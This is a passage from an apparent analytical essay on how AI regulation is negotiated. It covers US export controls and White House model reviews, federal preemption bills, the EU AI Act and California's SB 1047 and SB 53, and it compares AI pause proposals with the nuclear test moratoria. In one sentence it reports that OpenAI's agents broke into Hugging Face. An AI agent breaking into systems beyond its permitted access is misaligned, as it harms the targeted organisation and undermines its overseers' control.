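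The quarrel did affect how the dispute ended. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role. Wingrove and Metz's sources said Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction. Lutnick then withdrew the controls in a letter addressed to Brown.

### A bargain under threat

After June 12, each side gave something up. No one signed a pact, and most of the terms remain secret, but the public record includes these concessions:

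| Party | What it conceded | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new filter that blocks more harmless requests; earlier government access to important models; staff and computing power for joint research | The end of the export controls |
| OpenAI | A limited first release and changes it has not described | A public release within two weeks, without formal controls |
| The administration | Withdrawal of the export controls; no rules for open models in the August framework | Early access to models and a say in when firms release them |

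OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had made "many changes" in a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Firms also sent back objections to a draft of the August framework before officials finished it. A bargaining explanation predicts this kind of evidence, although it would be stronger if anyone could compare the drafts.

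The threat of a forced withdrawal can lead a firm to accept such a bargain. Suppose that delaying a release costs the firm *d*, that a forced withdrawal would cost it *L*, and that the firm puts the chance of a forced withdrawal at *p* if it refuses to wait. It will agree to the delay if *d* < *pL*. With invented costs of 2 and 20, the firm agrees whenever *p* is above 10%. Until June 12, a firm could reasonably put *p* close to zero, because Commerce had never forced a withdrawal.

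Using the threat was also risky for the government. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly. Commerce issued no similar public order that summer. The government may have lost interest, or firms may have learned to cooperate, so that the threat did not have to be carried out again.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* states as fact that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is likely, but a source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic lost access to its models. Google also gave the government early access to a model in July, apparently without a public confrontation. Some of this cooperation would probably have happened without a threat.

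It is also unclear how much Anthropic conceded. The company wrote that its commitments combined new proposals with work it was already doing, including nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government. By its account, CAISI's researchers found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter may have mattered less for fixing a weakness than for giving Lutnick something to point to when he reversed the order.

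Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted part of what the government wanted. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favoritism. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security gives a less flattering explanation, which is that large firms with access to the White House may prefer a private arrangement in which officials recognize them as trusted partners, because it keeps smaller competitors out. Officials appear to have understood the appeal, since a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

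The American case lacks the guarantees found in Spain and Sweden. In Spain, Suárez and the Communists each obtained protections that would be hard for the other to take back. Anthropic got its models back on conditions that Commerce could reconsider at any time. The United States therefore acquired a license requirement without a bargain. Firms and officials then bargained over how to lift it and what future releases would involve, under the threat of another order.

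### Safety powers in exchange for preemption

Congress could offer the firms something more secure, a federal law overriding the state ones. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to pass one without creating federal safety rules in return. The House version of Trump's budget bill included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws.

Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, opposed it. At the end of June, they agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on performers' voices and images. Blackburn abandoned the compromise about a day later, arguing that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed national protections. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

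The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. But Blackburn's objection is a clear case of the commitment problem. States would have lost their powers immediately in return for federal laws that Congress might never pass. Later that year, Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which might achieve part of what preemption would have, without giving anything in exchange.

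By 2026 some legislators were offering an exchange. The bipartisan House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would combine federal oversight of frontier models with a three-year preemption of state laws. The time limit makes the offer safer for the states, which would regain their powers if federal oversight disappointed them. It also makes the offer less valuable to the firms, which might still have federal duties after the state laws returned. A Senate draft followed in September.

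Other proposals focus on safety powers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. This is close to a licensing regime, except that companies would not have to pass the tests. The bill offers them no preemption of state law in return, so if it passed it would be an imposition by statute.

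The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced last summer, early attempts to address some of these issues. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence.

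### Why no exchange has closed

None of these proposals has become law, although alarm grew through the year. Mythos worried security officials in the spring, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to the structural explanation, such pressure should make a law more likely. It may have, but it also changed what each side wanted from the negotiations.

The administration had less need of a law once it could get early access to models without one. A statute would give it clearer authority, but would probably also subject it to deadlines, published criteria and judicial review. The largest developers also had less need of a law because they already had a working arrangement. Altman said after the release of GPT-5.6 that he expected the next review to go much more smoothly. But Anthropic, the firm that had suffered most from the lack of regulation, understandably asked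 for "strong regulation" that would apply to every frontier developer equally.

The summer made federal safety powers look both more necessary and more dangerous to Democrats. Those who most wanted the government to be able to stop a model had just watched an administration they distrusted do so by secret letter. The Center for American Progress imagined a scenario in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, giving it early access to new models before an election, and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Legislators who fear such abuse will ask for protections against the president as well as duties for the firms. This adds a third subject to the negotiation, where the parties already disagreed about safety duties and preemption.

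The firms disagree on what to ask for. Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against the May order while OpenAI supported it, a split much like that between Hardliners and Reformers in Przeworski's game. The hard-line firms won a delay of twelve days and perhaps the shorter review period. A legislator who made a deal with OpenAI could not be sure that the rest of the industry would stop trying to defeat it.

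Democrats also had little reason to settle before the November elections, and waiting strengthened their position. They won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and expects hearings and subpoenas, which could finally produce the text of the August framework.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis of the election results, judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. It also finds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The balance of power in Congress therefore changed mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so it is hard to attribute the improved prospects for a law to public concern about AI.

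Trump will still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override him. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. From January, neither party will be able to impose its version on the other, which is a condition for a pact in the theory of pacts. But in McFaul's postcommunist cases, an even balance of power usually led to long confrontation, so it may not produce a bargain here.

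An obvious exchange would give Democrats testing requirements and limits on the president's discretion, and give Republicans a single national standard that preempts state laws. Both parties would have to believe the terms would last, because Democrats would be relying on Trump's officials to enforce the safety rules and Republicans would be relying on later Congresses to keep the preemption.

### A practice and a statute

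The administration can end its present practice without anyone else's agreement. Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

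The June order is no firmer. Under its last section, it creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the government. A president can also undo such orders and rules quickly, as Trump did when he revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and later dropped a Biden rule that put model weights under export control.

Secrecy further weakens the August framework as a commitment, because a company cannot easily hold officials to a text it was not allowed to copy. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a firm had to do to get its model approved. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the text still unpublished in September. In early November, officials refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an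 agreement they had made after it sued, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If officials stopped reviewing models next spring, or began approving them for political reasons, the public might not find out for some time.

A practice can still outlast the people who started it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that institutions become durable once people have invested in them, and some of this investment has begun. Anthropic promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint work with the government, and the companies with early access to new models have a reason to defend the arrangement. Rustow's habituation would also make it more durable, as firms start to plan their release dates around a review. But these investments are only a few months old, and a company could redirect its staff and computers within weeks.

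A statute is harder to undo, because repealing it takes a majority in both houses and a president willing to sign. It can also set the standard a model must meet and let a court decide whether officials applied it fairly. But an administration that disliked the law could leave the testing office unstaffed, and a standard written for the models of 2027 might be useless for those of 2029.

Congress could also make the present practice permanent without setting any safety standard. If the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act and Trump signed it, the Commerce Department would have much firmer authority to restrict foreign access to a model. As long as firms cannot sort their users by nationality, this authority would in effect let the department withdraw a model from everyone.

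## Does negotiation change the rules or only record what was already decided? The European Union and California

Outsiders can compare drafts of the AI laws that the European Union and California enacted, which they cannot do for the White House's August framework. In both places the industry, the institutions and many of the negotiators stayed the same while the text changed, so comparing drafts is a fairly direct way to find out what negotiation altered.

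### A product law that lacked rules for models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices and required companies to check "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before putting them on the market. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that the Commission adapted these checks from EU product safety law. That law also covers toys and machinery.

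The structural explanation accounts well for this beginning. The EU had about 450 million consumers and decades of experience in regulating what companies sell them. Its regulations bind companies directly, and this one also covers foreign providers if their systems' results affect people in the EU, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). An American firm could therefore avoid the rules only by giving up the EU market. Some kind of AI law was likely, whoever negotiated it.

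But product law regulates a product according to what it is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The proposal had no separate rules for such models. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023 (*Taxonomy to Regulation*, 2024). The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and let the Commission work out the details later. Parliament, which finished its position after ChatGPT became famous, wrote a list of duties for the developers of every "foundation model", its term for the large models on which other companies build products.

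ChatGPT's success changed conditions and made rules for models much harder to leave out, but it did not determine what those rules would be.

### The talks of late 2023

By October 2023, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission were moving toward a tiered system, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. On November 10, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models, and a technical meeting broke down. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

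Mistral, a young French company, published some of its models for anyone to use, and Germany had a similar firm, Aleph Alpha. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, openly lobbied for exemptions that would help open-source providers such as Mistral. Large American technology companies and a German open-source group also lobbied.

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks. The table compares it with the two sides' positions.

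| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with binding duties | All foundation models | None, beyond a code of conduct | All general-purpose models, with more duties for those that pose "systemic risk" |
| Duties for every developer | Assess and reduce risks with help from independent experts; document the model; register it in an EU database | Publish basic information about the model | Document the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
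| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None, since the full list covered everyone | None | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because they have at least 10,000 registered business users. In late 2023 the threshold probably covered GPT-4 and very few other models, and none that Mistral had published.

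Each side got something it had demanded. Parliament got binding duties and fines, while the three governments got a much shorter list of duties for most developers. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk. The Act also lets firms show compliance by following a code of practice that they help to write, which resembles what the three governments had wanted in place of binding rules.

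The final Act is far lighter for most developers than Parliament's June position, but not very different from the tiers that negotiators were discussing in October. Compared with the October plan, the three governments' objection may have gained them little beyond a few exemptions and a high threshold, although that plan was itself a product of negotiation.

They also had less power to stop the law than their size suggests. They represented about 47% of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries, so they needed one more. Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and failing to agree could have left the law to a new Parliament with different priorities. Both sides therefore had reason to settle. Macron criticized the deal within days, but all 27 governments approved it the following February, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

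Negotiation continued over the details. When the code of practice came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, though it still has to comply with the Act. Under the three governments' original proposal, refusing would have carried no penalty at first.

Under the Act, a developer needs no license or other official approval to train or release a model, although the Commission can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal. However, an outside body must check some high-risk systems before they are sold, which resembles licensing for particular uses of AI.

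### Reopening the deadlines

The EU delayed the duties on high-risk systems, which had been due to apply on 2 August 2026, rather than the rules for models. It did so even though the high-risk duties came from the original 2021 proposal and had caused less conflict in the final talks.

In July 2025 a group of large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the duties on both models and high-risk systems. The Commission proposed amendments that November in its Digital Omnibus package. Under its proposal, the high-risk duties would begin once technical standards were ready, with a final date for each of two types of system. Parliament and the Council instead fixed the start at those final dates: December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope. They reached a political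 agreement in May 2026 and formally adopted the text in June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley reports, six days before the old deadline.

The legislators also added bans that the Commission had not proposed. From 2 December 2026, the Act prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), says the amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. The package therefore loosened some rules and tightened others, as a bargain would, though it is not clear that anyone accepted the delay in return for the bans.

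Much of the delay has a structural explanation, which is that the technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to use them to turn the Act's general requirements into working procedures. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to the wish to have standards and guidelines ready first. But unfinished standards were also a convenient argument for companies that wanted a delay anyway.

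The rules for models survived the reopening. The companies had also asked for a pause in these rules and did not get one. The Commission's power to fine model developers began on schedule in August 2026. This is some evidence that the 2023 compromise was durable. The largest developers had already had a year to comply, and most had signed the code, so they had less to gain from a delay than a manufacturer still waiting for a standard.

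### California's first bill and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills on frontier models. The first, SB 1047, changed a good deal before it reached the governor. The April 2024 version, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual reports and charge them fees. Legislators later dropped the division and gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

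The late version, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), was still demanding. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Each developer would have assessed the risk itself, so no permit would have been needed. But the attorney general could have sued a developer who misjudged it and asked a court to intervene.

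Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and said safety protocols "must be adopted".

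The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener replied that the companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

### What the second bill left out

A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53. The table sets the two texts side by side.

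| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main firms covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above the same computing threshold, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Protect the model from theft; be able to shut it down fully; write a safety protocol | No separate duties |
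| Before or at release | Test for critical harm; add safeguards; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a report on the model; large firms add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, though large firms must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
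| Companies that rent out computing power | Identify customers who could train a covered model; be able to shut their work down | No duties |
| Updating the definitions | Binding regulations, which the Board must approve | Advice to the legislature from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum fine on a developer | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

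SB 1047's larger fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The first such fine could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, ten times SB 53's limit, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and the developer must then follow it. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over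 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Like the EU's Act, SB 53 does not require a general license to develop models. It partly solves the commitment problem that Wiener raised, because a firm that breaks a published promise can now face a fine. But the firm can still change its promises, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

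### Who asked for the changes

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to study the subject: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It recommended making developers publish more about their models, protecting whistleblowers, encouraging outside evaluation, and collecting reports of harmful incidents. It also advised lawmakers to design thresholds that could change with the technology. SB 53 adopted most of these ideas in some form.

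SB 53 departed from the experts' report on two points: outside evaluation and which firms to cover. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that a version of the bill from the summer of 2025 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement. The experts had also warned against general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, because a small company can build an influential and dangerous model. Legislators nevertheless made the heaviest duties depend on revenue.

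The best evidence of bargaining is an analysis from September 2025 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). It lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

- They removed the audits.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
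- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused actual harm.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked legislators for these concessions but still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They used the experts' warning to attack the revenue threshold and complained about the fines and the reporting rules. Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

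The more important negotiation was probably with Newsom. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking him for "working with us to refine the legislation". The votes suggest why Newsom mattered so much. SB 1047 passed the state Senate by 30 to 9 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on SB 53, so weakening the bill made almost no difference to its support there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and SB 1047 had six too few, so Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

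Newsom's stated objections do not fully explain the changes. SB 53 removed the strict standards, but it kept the computing threshold he had criticized in 2024 and imposed its main duties only on richer companies, so it did little about his worry over small but dangerous models. His decision to sign it suggests that the burden on developers had mattered more to him than the choice of threshold, though he could also say that he now had the expert study he had wanted.

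Anthropic's position changed most clearly. In 2024 it asked for amendments to SB 1047 and, after getting many of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because precise testing requirements might quickly become outdated. On September 8, 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety.

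This fits the adapted version of Przeworski's game, in which a firm supports a binding rule if it expects to do well under it. But the explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as firms with similar practices, and none of them is among the bill's registered supporters. OpenAI had publicly opposed SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat firms as complying with state rules if they had joined the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a narrower version, which lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

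### What else changed between 2024 and 2025

The two California bills come close to a controlled comparison because they had the same author, went to the same governor and involved mostly the same companies. Newsom's office cited the same fact in both years, that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. In 2024 he tied it to his responsibility to regulate carefully, and in 2025 his office used it to argue that the state should lead. The size of the industry therefore cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

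Other conditions did change. Bommasani and colleagues describe rapid improvements in AI reasoning after the veto, and growing evidence that models could help novices with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them. More firms were also publishing safety frameworks, which made a duty to publish one easier to accept.

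National politics had changed too. In his veto message, Newsom had pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. By the time he signed SB 53, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave the absence of federal standards as a reason for California to provide a model.

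Both the bill and the conditions therefore changed, and only two of the four possible combinations occurred.

| | Strict bill | Lighter bill |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of 2024 | Newsom vetoed it | Never tried |
| Conditions of 2025 | Never tried in California | Newsom signed it |

If Newsom would have signed a bill like SB 53 in 2024, the concessions explain his move from veto to signature, but if he would have signed SB 1047 in 2025, the change in conditions explains it. His 2024 veto message gives some support for the first explanation, since he said he wanted safety protocols and had just signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills.

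New York offers a rough test of the second possibility. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated ones. After negotiations with the governor, the law now limits fines for repeated violations to $3 million. Growing risks and federal inaction were evidently not enough to get the governor to accept the stricter penalties. But New York's negotiators could copy what California had just done, so the two cases are not independent.

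In California, the bill became weaker while the evidence of danger grew. On a simple structural account, more dangerous models should lead to stricter law. Changing conditions may have made Newsom more willing to sign something, but they do not easily explain why the audits were dropped and the fines reduced. The dated amendments and the committee's statement of their purpose explain these changes much better.

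### Similar rules from different negotiations

The EU and California reached similar results through different institutions. Both identify the most important models by the amount of computing power used to train them. They require the developers of those models to assess severe risks or disclose how they do so, and to report serious incidents. A structuralist would expect these similarities, since both governments were regulating the same few firms and knew less about the models than the firms did. Copying also explains some of the similarity, since the Assembly committee says that SB 53 draws on the EU's Act.

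The firms' own practices may explain more. In a later statement, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Duties that leading developers had already accepted were relatively easy to put into law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its plan about two weeks before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. If existing practice limits what a legislature can pass, negotiators have less freedom than their arguments suggest, and much of the bargaining takes place earlier, when firms decide what to promise.

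The two laws differ most in what officials can do. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, whereas California's attorney general can only seek fines under SB 53. The EU's long practice of product regulation explains this difference fairly well, because officials there already had the power to remove unsafe goods from the market. But California's legislature had passed a bill that would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous release, so the state's weaker outcome is due in large part to Newsom's veto.

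Newsom has since changed his position. In November 2026 he proposed shutdown authority and mandatory outside oversight. SB 1047 had contained a version of both, and legislators had given up audits again while negotiating SB 53. Models had become far more capable by the time of his proposal, which suggests that the terms of 2025 reflected how dangerous AI then seemed as well as who was bargaining. However, Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he can propose strict rules without having to negotiate or enforce them.

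## Can rivals agree to stop? Moratoria on nuclear tests and on advanced AI

No authority can fine the United States or China the way California can fine a company that breaks SB 53 or the European Commission can fine one that breaks the AI Act. If the two governments agreed to stop developing more advanced AI, each would keep its promise only while that served it better than cheating. AI companies face the same problem if they promise each other to slow down and no law backs the promise. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also faced it when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. Their moratorium collapsed after less than three years, and a narrower treaty followed in 1963.

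### When holding back pays

Suppose two rivals decide in each period whether to hold back or race. Each gets *R* if both hold back and a smaller amount, *P*, if both race. A rival who races while the other holds back gets *T*, the largest amount, and leaves the other with less than *P*. If they made this choice only once, both would race, because each gets more by racing whatever the other does.

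They can do better if they expect to keep meeting. Each can hold back on the understanding that any cheating will end the agreement for good. A cheat then gets *T* for one period and *P* in every later one, while a rival who keeps the agreement gets *R* throughout. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight each gives to the next period compared with the present one. Restraint holds if:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

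With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, so both rivals must care about the next period at least half as much as about this one. If cheating goes undetected for three periods, the cheater collects 5 three times before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises to the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. The table also includes a case in which cheating brings 21, as it might if a short lead in AI let one side pull far ahead.

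| Periods before the rival notices | Weight needed if cheating brings 5 | Weight needed if cheating brings 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Rivals with a weight of 0.7 would keep the agreement only in the case with a threshold of 0.50. They would break it in the other five cases, however skillful their negotiators were. The speed of detection is a structural condition that helps determine which bargains can hold.

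*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) proves a version in which the rival notices cheating with probability *ψ* in each period. The threshold then becomes (*T* − *R*)/[(*T* − *R*) + *ψ*(*R* − *P*)]. With the original payoffs and a one-in-four chance of detection, it is 0.8, about the same as for a delay of three periods.

Both formulas assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to a race. A government that expects to win may prefer to race, in which case better detection will not make it hold back.

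### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Public alarm about fallout grew over the next few years. On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both first carried out tests they had already planned.

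That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten ships could detect even fairly small explosions. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to suspend tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would open. Both superpowers hurried to finish their tests, and the Soviet Union held its last one on November 3.

The three governments had made parallel promises without signing anything, and they soon disagreed about detection. In January 1959 American officials presented new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded inside a huge cavity would produce a much weaker shock. Inspecting suspicious sites was the obvious remedy, but the Americans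 wanted about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets, who feared spying, offered three.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again, though he promised to give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said his country would not test unless the West did. France had made no promise and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare a new series of tests. The Soviet Union announced the tests at the end of August and began them on September 1. It carried out more than fifty in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

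The moratorium probably collapsed because testing had become more valuable to Khrushchev, who was behind in long-range missiles and wanted to look strong over Berlin. In the terms of the game, *T* had grown. He could also end the moratorium without breaking a treaty. Poor detection does not explain the collapse, since he announced the tests and carried most of them out in the open air.

The 1963 treaty better supports the idea that the ability to detect violations limits which bargains can hold. The talks had come close to a complete ban, but the Soviets would accept no more than three inspections a year and the Americans wanted at least seven. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow dropped underground tests from the agreement and settled the rest in less than two weeks.

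| Where the test takes place | How a rival could notice it in 1963 | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere | Aircraft and ground stations collected radioactive debris | Banned |
| Under water | Listening devices picked up the sound from far away | Banned |
| In space | Few methods existed until special satellites were in orbit | Banned |
| Underground | Seismographs could confuse a small explosion with an earthquake | Allowed, unless debris crossed a border |

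Space is a partial exception. The United States launched its first satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions there in October 1963, two months after the three governments signed the treaty. Tests in space were expensive and less useful, so governments were probably less tempted to cheat.

Limits on detection help to explain which test ban was possible, but not when the leaders accepted it. Their changing interests better explain the timing. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, when each side could already detect the other's, and the United States and Britain made similar offers in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused each time. By the summer of 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, the Soviet Union had quarreled openly with China, and each superpower had just finished a large series of tests.

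After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, both superpowers kept competing but moved their nuclear tests underground, where they carried out hundreds more. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and that halt lasted more than thirty years. By the early 1990s seismographs had become much better at detecting underground tests, but the Cold War had also ended, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the halt.

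### The labs call for a slower pace

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No developer paused. A second public statement, in October 2025, called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it.

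By 2026 similar requests were coming from inside the industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June Anthropic asked developers to build a way to slow or stop together if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers also signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

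In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

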